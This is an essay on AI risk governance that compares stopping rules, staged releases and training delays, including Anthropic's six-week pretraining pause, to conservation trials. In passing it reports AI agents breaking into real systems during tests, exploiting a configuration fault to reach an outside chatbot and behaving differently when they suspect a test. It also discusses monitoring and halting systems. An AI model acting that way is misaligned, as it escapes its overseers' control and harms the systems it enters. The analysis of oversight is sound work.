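Restricted access can also be a trial of a model's effect on the world. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, so that they could secure their software. In June it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them, which defenders must do before they can fix them.

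A comparison group might have made the benefit clearer. Anthropic chose the organisations, so any difference between their security and that of others could reflect the reasons for choosing them as well as the model's effect. A random draw among equally suitable organisations, like the one that assigned the badger culls, would avoid this problem. The idea is an inference from field trials, and it would leave some important software unprotected for the sake of the comparison.

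Small trials are bad at finding rare harms. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. At that rate, one per 47,000 runs, a pilot of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including one, so a developer would have learned little from a clean pilot. The true rate for a model with real internet access could be much higher, because Anthropic searched every run in which it thought access was possible, and the search missed some incidents.

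The effects must also stay inside the trial. Releasing insects in a single field is not a small trial if they can fly to other fields. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) explains that when OpenAI's staff use a new model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk, even though few people use the model.

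### Who can stop the work?

A stopping rule needs an indicator that changes before the damage is permanent, and someone with the power and motive to act on it. Governments have recommended such rules for AI since at least 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes how companies can set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards for each, and prepare to pause development or deployment if the safeguards are missing.

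Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, this also applies to development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The final decision therefore rests with people whose company gains from going ahead. However, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in September 2026 the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". This refusal shows that the rule can stop a release, but not that it would if a rival were about to take the lead.

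AISI applied a stopping rule to its own safety work. After the incident in its test, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a reassessment of how it designs them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had made the changes by the start of October and could resume most testing. Publishing the conditions first made it harder for AISI to restart for convenience. However, all three are changes to procedure. A conservation manager who resumed removing a predator with better monitoring equipment would also want evidence that the birds were safer. The equivalent for AISI, inferred from conservation practice, would be a series of trial runs against dummy targets, with a maximum number of escapes set beforehand.

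How quickly a company can stop depends on how long it takes to notice a problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision. OpenAI has dealt best with the last step. Its paper *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running on OpenAI's research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the output also stops. This is a better default than most conservation projects have, since an introduced snail species can persist after its managers lose their funding.

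Noticing a problem and deciding what to do about it can each take far longer than the halt itself. 日本時事新聞 reports that, on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a configuration fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. If most of that time went on deciding what to do, a 35-second halt would hardly have shortened the episode. One of Anthropic's cases happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using a first scan that flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further cases as serious.

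Monitoring on this scale is expensive, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports. A company that falls behind its rivals will be tempted to cut monitoring, as conservation agencies often do.

Outsiders could strengthen the motive to stop. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that developers give independent evaluators the same kind of access to internal systems, staff and documents that employees have. The evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have clear ways to escalate concerns. This would help with noticing harm, but less with stopping it unless somebody had to act on the evaluators' warnings. The Maria Island report was also a clear warning from people with good access.

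Safety projects could have stopping rules too, though this is again an inference. If Dai is right that research on a visible problem mainly brings deployment forward, a funder might decide in advance to move its money once company leaders make solving the problem a condition for release.

### Hosted models and published weights

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust the model's alignment. As more people use the model, the company replaces isolation with other safeguards. The order resembles the World Health Organization's phases for modified mosquitoes and puts the most easily reversed steps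 first.

Even the last of these stages is partly reversible, because the model still runs on computers that the company controls. The company can add a filter, ban a user or withdraw the model. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and run the model privately, and the developer has no control over those copies. Control Room stops models on OpenAI's own research infrastructure, so it could not stop a copy on someone else's computer.

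In the earlier example of an action with a 55% chance of doing good, acting at once was worth 1 + 4.05q, where q is the chance that somebody will be able and willing to undo a mistake. That is about 4.6 for a hosted model with q at 0.9, and 1 for published weights, where q is zero.

Publishing a model can still be right. Outside researchers can examine it in ways that a company might not permit, and no company or government can later take it away. People who fear concentrated power see that permanence as a benefit. But it also means that nobody can correct errors afterwards, so the case for publishing has to be stronger beforehand.

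Conservation practice suggests that developers who plan to publish a model's weights should first host the model and watch how people use it, though they may not learn enough from this. Users of a hosted model work under filters and monitoring, which people with the weights can remove. Releasing self-limiting mosquitoes to learn about a gene drive has the same weakness, because their modification dies out and a gene drive is designed to spread.

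Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't undo everything either. It doesn't recover stolen data, and rivals who have seen what is possible will keep trying to match it. Customers may also come to depend on the model, as Macquarie Island's skuas depended on rabbits, so that withdrawing it causes new harm.

### What waiting costs

For AI, it is hard to estimate how much people would learn from a delay and how much they would lose by it, but cyber defence offers a fairly clear example. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI argues that the world is in a "defender's window", a period in which AI gives those who protect computers an advantage that may not last. Defenders should therefore get capable models before attackers do.

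In an invented example, defenders with early access can fix 100 serious flaws a month, and attackers will have an equally good model in three months whatever the developer does. Restricting access for two months gives defenders a head start of 200 fixes, and restricting it for three gives them 300. A fourth month adds nothing to the head start, and it leaves organisations outside the programme without the model when attackers already have one as good. The best length of the restriction therefore depends mostly on how soon attackers will have an equally good model. This is why restricted first access can be better than both immediate release and indefinite secrecy.

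Companies that sell AI have an interest in concluding that delay has large downsides, much as an agency that has already bred animals for release has an interest in releasing them. One safeguard, by analogy with the value of information, is to ask what the delay is for. AISI's pause had a programme of work and an end. A pause in which nobody investigates anything has the same downsides and produces no new knowledge, though it may still reduce risk if other people's defences improve in the meantime.

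### How AI differs from an ecosystem

Experiments on individual models can be repeated far more easily than any wildlife project. A developer can run the same test thousands of times, change one instruction and run it again. Almost nothing comparable is possible for the industry as a whole, since nobody can compare several worlds where Anthropic was founded with several where it wasn't. Countries and American states can adopt different AI laws, but companies, models and researchers cross their borders, so a law also affects places that haven't adopted it. The badger trial had this kind of spillover only in a narrow ring around each culling area.

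AI also changes faster than most monitoring can follow. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress in capabilities has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. AISI published its study of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October, three months after the incident, which is extremely fast by conservation standards. Within another three weeks, people were already arguing about the safety report on Mythos 5.2. The study kept some of its value because Järviniemi and colleagues had found similar behaviour in models from other companies. A finding about how AI agents in general treat a test will stay useful longer than one about a particular model, so slow studies should aim for general findings.

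The third difference is that people respond to the procedures themselves and may try to influence the results, unlike the rabbits that multiplied when the cats died. A company that must stop when it finds a dangerous ability has a reason not to search thoroughly for one. It may also choose indicators it expects to satisfy. Independent evaluators and reporting channels for staff reduce this problem. Under OpenAI's policy, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, but the company's own advisory group settles disagreements about publishing it.

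Researchers who want to improve the lives of wild animals have made a similar comparison. Their interventions could also help or harm, but some of them deny that this is a reason to hold back. They recommend adaptive management, with each intervention designed as an experiment with several sites, untreated sites for comparison and repeatable methods, so that even a failure would produce knowledge. They also suggest looking for reference systems, which are existing or historical ecosystems where animals live comparatively well, to use as targets.

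Research on wild animal welfare and AI strategy have nearly opposite problems. Researchers have plenty of places to try a change to animals' lives, but ecologists have mostly recorded the size of populations, not how individuals fare. AI developers can record almost everything a model does, but they have no reference system, since no society has yet lived safely alongside AI far more capable than people. A failed experiment also produces knowledge only if people notice the failure and can still use what they learned. Both conditions hold for a trial on a few fields and for a research model in a sealed environment, but they might not hold for the release of a system that could resist being switched off.

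The same researchers concede that ecological projects rarely have enough money for monitoring, but they hope a field that takes uncertainty seriously from the start will do better.

### Familiar problems and the very long run

The argument about unawareness leads DiGiovanni to object to the whole comparison. Even if small trials, stopping rules and reversible steps have worked well in conservation, DiGiovanni thinks this past success is only very weak evidence about an action's total consequences.

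The writer Brian Tomasik gives the example of an altruist in 1800 who might have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection and cooperative institutions were worth promoting, and would probably have been right about the next two centuries. DiGiovanni replies that human welfare over that period depended mainly on familiar social and economic forces. The value of the very long run may depend on something else, such as how superintelligent systems colonise space. A strategy that worked through the familiar forces could be useless over the very long run, or worse than its alternatives.

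DiGiovanni rejects using weak evidence as a tie-breaker, because the options are not tied. A small point in favour of one option need not settle which is better, as with the extra wish in the charity example.

DiGiovanni also doubts the fallback of gathering money, influence or knowledge so that wiser people can decide later. Building a movement could draw dangerous attention to AI. Saving money and doing research but sharing it selectively look much safer, but other donors might copy the saver and leave an urgent project without funds, and researchers' findings might lead them to attempt something worse than they otherwise would have. DiGiovanni thinks that dismissing these risks as quibbles, as most people would, gives undeserved priority to intended consequences.

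The objection succeeds against the claim that a good pilot shows an action to be best for the whole future. It is much weaker when applied to the next few decades, where the mechanisms are partly known and DiGiovanni gives no evidence that research often makes decisions worse. Someone who wants to know whether a monitor catches more misbehaviour than it hides can use all six procedures without taking a view on space colonisation.

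### Options that other people will hold

Karnofsky's objection that a power may pass to people with other aims applies even over a few years. In *Quotes* he calls giving a government the option to go either way "not a neutral intervention", and adds that people in the field have wanted governments to have more power at some times and less at others. Almost any policy centralises or decentralises power, so it has a high chance of doing harm. Staying out of politics does not avoid this risk, because politicians also respond to what alignment research suggests about how hard alignment is.

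This is a serious problem for the advice to take reversible steps first. A law that lets officials halt dangerous AI projects looks reversible, as they need never use it and a later parliament can repeal it. Suppose the power would do 10 units of good in the hands of people who share its authors' aims and 10 units of harm in the hands of people who don't. It is then worth creating only if the chance of good hands is above one half. Now suppose the law expires after a few years unless parliament renews it, which cuts the benefit to 8 but the harm to 4. With s as the chance of good hands, the law is worth

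8s − 4(1 − s),

which is positive when s is above one third.

Expiry dates, published criteria and court review can all make an option less dangerous in the wrong hands. Recommending them for AI is an inference, and they have limits. People who would abuse a power may also be able to renew it, and a criterion narrow enough to prevent abuse could exclude the emergency it was meant for. The concern about the wrong hands is weakest when an option affects only its owner's work. For example, whoever inherits Control Room can stop OpenAI's research models but gains no power over anyone else's.

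## How would these procedures apply to a decision to delay AI training?

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of the model's weights. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

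Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment and related work. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that the company will extend the delay if it has not made satisfactory progress on safety and security by January.

OpenAI had stopped more abruptly, pausing training of its latest models in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, counts this as the company's second halt in three months and reports that OpenAI expected to need more. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI was reacting to faults it had seen, while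 Anthropic said no incident had prompted its delay.

### Arguments for and against delay

The main argument for delay is that safety work needs time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that companies must improve AI capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. Others want a much longer delay. Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop, not just slow down. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) calls a 14-day wait inadequate.

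Amodei also hopes that other companies will follow Anthropic's example. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But Amodei admits that being the leading company speeds up the field as well as making the example more powerful. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety practices.

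There is little evidence yet that companies copy each other's delays. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's September call within a day, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already dissented. But agreeing in public is much easier than delaying a model, and although OpenAI did pause that month, it did so after incidents involving its own agents.

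The most common objection to a delay is that rivals will catch up. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. For this reason among others, he opposes stopping AI development altogether and says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Some supporters of a slowdown think this objection exaggerates the danger from China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) argues that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to steal or learn from. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) points out that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. But both replies address competition between countries, so they do little to reassure a company worried about a domestic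 rival.

A delay may also let progress build up and arrive all at once. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) favours a wait before staff use a new model but not a delay in training the next one, because that would create an "algorithmic overhang". Researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay, and the next model would use them all at once. Computing power can accumulate too. If a company's supply quadruples every year (an invented rate), a training run that starts six weeks late can use 17% more computing power, and one that starts a year late can use four times as much.

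Finally, a delay may shift influence to less careful developers. Roger Dearnaley put numbers on this in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If things have about an 80% chance of going right when Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly, but only 60% when somebody else does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. Dearnaley used this to explain why Anthropic doesn't stop completely, but thought the actual delay was worthwhile.

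### An estimate of two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The Project used a model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI systems increasingly speed up the research that produces their successors. It assumed that the delay would postpone one pretraining run while the company's other research continued.

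A simple formula shows how six weeks could shrink so much. Suppose the speed of research depends only on how far it has already got. If a measure slows research by a share s for 42 days, every later milestone then arrives

42 × s

days late. A postponement of two to three days corresponds to a slowdown of 5% to 7%. This formula is far simpler than the Project's model, but it helps to show which assumptions matter:

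| What happens during the six weeks | Slowdown | Postponement |
|---|---|---|
| The run would not have started before January anyway | 0% | 0 days |
| Only the pretraining run waits | 6% | 2.5 days |
| Moving staff to safety work slows research by a further 10 points | 16% | 6.7 days |
| All capabilities research stops | 100% | 42 days |

The most important assumption is that other research continues. If all of it stopped, the delay would be about 17 times as long. The estimate would also be too low if it leaves out the transfer of more than 100 staff, though the 10 points in the table are a guess. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than the model's estimate.

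The first row is about the baseline. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the "delay" did not change the schedule. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is plausible, but it would not help outsiders measure a real one.

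In the same model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay if Anthropic maintains it throughout takeoff, because it applies to each new model. Lifland expects it to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the model to look further ahead and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

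### Later is not always safer

The estimate of two to three days gives only the size of the delay. Whether a later arrival is better depends partly on what people do with the extra time and partly on the risk from the AI systems they use in the meantime. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes both effects in an economic model. Slower capabilities research gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each level of AI, but it also exposes people to that level's dangers for longer.

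Suppose the best AI systems carry a 1% risk of catastrophe each month, and better ones normally replace them after six months. The total risk over those six months is about 6%. A slowdown that keeps them in place for twelve months lowers the total only if the extra safety work brings the average monthly risk below 0.5%.

In Gan's baseline case, moving computing power from customers to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on how productive Gan assumes safety research to be, but they suggest that the work Anthropic does during its delay could matter more than the new starting date.

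The size of the postponement can still affect the sign, because it determines how much of its lead a company gives up. Take Dearnaley's figures, and suppose Anthropic has a 40% chance of building the most powerful AI first. The chance that things go right is

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60% = 68%.

Now suppose the safety work done during the delay raises Anthropic's 80% to 81%, while the delay lowers its chance of being first by d percentage points. The overall chance changes by

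0.4 − 0.21d

percentage points, so the delay backfires if d is above 1.9. To connect this with the estimate, suppose also that Anthropic could finish anywhere from 80 days before its nearest rival to 120 days after, with every gap in that range equally likely. Each day of postponement then costs it half a percentage point:

| Postponement for Anthropic | Chance of being first | Change in the chance that things go right |
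|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | +0.4 points |
| 2.5 days | 38.75% | +0.1 points |
| 6.7 days | 36.65% | −0.3 points |
| 42 days | 19% | −4.0 points |

In this example, the sign changes at just under four days. Lifland cites the short postponement as a weakness of Anthropic's delay, but the shortness also weakens the main objection to the delay. A company that gives up only two or three days of progress loses little ground to its rivals and keeps the benefit of the safety work.

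Stopping all research for six weeks would free more people for safety work, so the last row probably understates the benefit. But even if the stop made Anthropic's AI perfectly safe, the total would be 0.19 × 100% + 0.81 × 60% = 67.6%, slightly below the original 68%.

These results depend heavily on the 20-point difference between Anthropic's chance of its AI going right and its rivals' chance, a figure one commenter used as an illustration. If the rivals' AI had a 75% chance of going right, the delay would be beneficial up to about 13 days of postponement. If the rivals were as careful as Anthropic, losing the lead would do no harm. People who run a company are badly placed to judge how much more careful they are than their competitors.

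### Working through the decision

If a six-week delay by one company does more harm than good, the most likely reason is therefore that a less careful rival gets ahead. Computing power would build up only modestly in six weeks. The delay could also create false assurance if the public or the company's staff came to believe that six weeks of work had made the next model safe, but published test results would make that belief easier to correct.

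Some important outcomes can change within weeks. Anthropic can hire outsiders to try to steal dummy model weights, test whether a new alignment method reduces misbehaviour in its existing models, and check whether staff who moved to safety work are still doing it. It can also track whether other companies announce delays or bring releases forward.

Outsiders could check whether capabilities research has slowed by looking at how the company uses its computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish a breakdown of this use every two weeks and that an independent auditor verify it. In their example, a company without restraint uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research. Three such reports would fit into a six-week delay. They would include descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities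 research, so that readers could judge whether the company had labelled them honestly.

Dean and Larsen warn that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. With further measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. Without such an audit, even a rule like the 14-day wait is hard to verify. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that this is because a company could do the forbidden research on unmonitored computers.

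Anthropic's stated condition for restarting is that it must be satisfied with its progress. OpenAI's was that it must be "confident" in its additional safeguards. Both leave the company to decide afterwards what counts as enough. More specific thresholds could look like this, although all the numbers are illustrations and no company has adopted them:

| Indicator | Restart in January if | Extend by six weeks if |
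|---|---|---|
| Security of the weights | Outside testers fail to copy dummy weights in 60 attempts | Any attempt succeeds |
| Alignment | A new method halves serious misbehaviour in tests that its developers had not seen | The improvement is smaller, or appears only when the model suspects a test |
| Use of computing power | The audited share for capabilities research is at least 15 points below October's | The fall is smaller, since the slowdown has hardly begun |

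Sixty failed attempts would be fairly good evidence that a similar attack succeeds less than 5% of the time, though a government's hackers may be more skilled than the testers. A 15-point fall would be well above the auditors' expected error, so it would probably be real.

It is harder to set a threshold for ending the delay because of a rival. Anthropic could restart early if a clearly less careful developer were about to overtake it, but it would have to judge this from rumours and product releases. It would also nearly always be able to find such a rival when it wanted to restart. One safeguard would be to require the agreement of the independent evaluators who now work inside the company before it could restart for this reason. The delay also needs an upper limit. If two extensions brought no progress on security or alignment, a third would probably teach the company little, and the company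 should then decide whether to change its methods or abandon the run.

Anthropic can quickly reverse most of a decision to delay training. It can start the run on any day and move staff back to their old teams, while keeping any security improvements made during the delay. It can't recover lost time or a lost lead. But starting too soon could be worse, because a thief who copied the new model's weights could keep them forever. Security is therefore the best reason to wait, since the company can improve it before training starts.

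The 14-day wait is easier to adjust, because Anthropic can change its length with each model. Two weeks may be enough to find faults that show up quickly. If testers completed 10,000 runs a day, they would have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 47,000 runs, the rate at which Anthropic's first search found break-ins to real systems. But two weeks is too short to reveal a fault that appears only after a month of continuous work. annawang suggests starting such waits at 10 days and possibly raising them to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to surface.

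A company that delays training can learn what the delay costs and how much its security improves in six weeks. But it also needs to know what its rivals would have done without the delay, how advanced their unreleased models are, and whether the world's overall risk has changed, none of which it can observe. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a way to share some of this knowledge. A developer whose model failed tests for dangerous capabilities would pause and notify the others, who would pause related research too. All of them would restart only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

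### Six weeks alone or years together

Whether a delay helps or harms can depend on how many developers take part, much as the net effect of a badger cull could depend on how many farms lay just outside it. When one company delays alone, all its rivals can keep training. If all the leading developers delay equally, none of them falls behind the others, and the less careful ones also have more time for safety work.

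In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. One signatory warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

The AI Futures Project thinks the world needs much more than six weeks and, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI by about a year. They think a year would probably still be too short, and recommend using it to set up a more lasting policy. Lifland doubts that the United States could slow down for many years without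 an agreement with China, because its lead over China is much shorter than that.

| | One company, six weeks | Many developers, several years |
|---|---|---|
| Time for safety work | Weeks, at one company | Years, at all of them |
| Lead over less careful developers | Shrinks | Unchanged if everyone complies |
| Build-up of chips and better methods | Small | Large unless the agreement limits it |
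| Most likely way to do harm | A less careful rival gets ahead | Somebody cheats in secret, or abuses the power to enforce the agreement |
| How it ends | The company restarts | The members must agree when it is safe |

A long agreement can therefore do good where a short delay by one company does harm. In the earlier example, a company that stopped all its research for six weeks lowered the chance that things go right by about four percentage points. Suppose that an agreement among all developers would raise it by 10 points if everyone complied, but lower it by 18 if somebody broke the agreement in secret and got ahead. With c as the probability of cheating, the agreement changes the chance by

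10(1 − c) − 18c

percentage points, which is positive if c is below 36%. If cheating is more likely than that, the long agreement does harm, while a short delay like Anthropic's could still do a little good.

Proposals for long delays emphasize verification because of the risk of cheating. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. The research restrictions should also limit the build-up of better methods that annawang worries about.

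A short pause might also help bring about a long agreement. Lifland would like AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States and China negotiate, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. If such a pause would lose 4 points without an agreement and gain 10 with one, it is worth trying when the chance of an agreement is above 4/14, or about 29%.

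Recent evidence on that chance is mixed. Condon reports that in September Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep AI safe. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".
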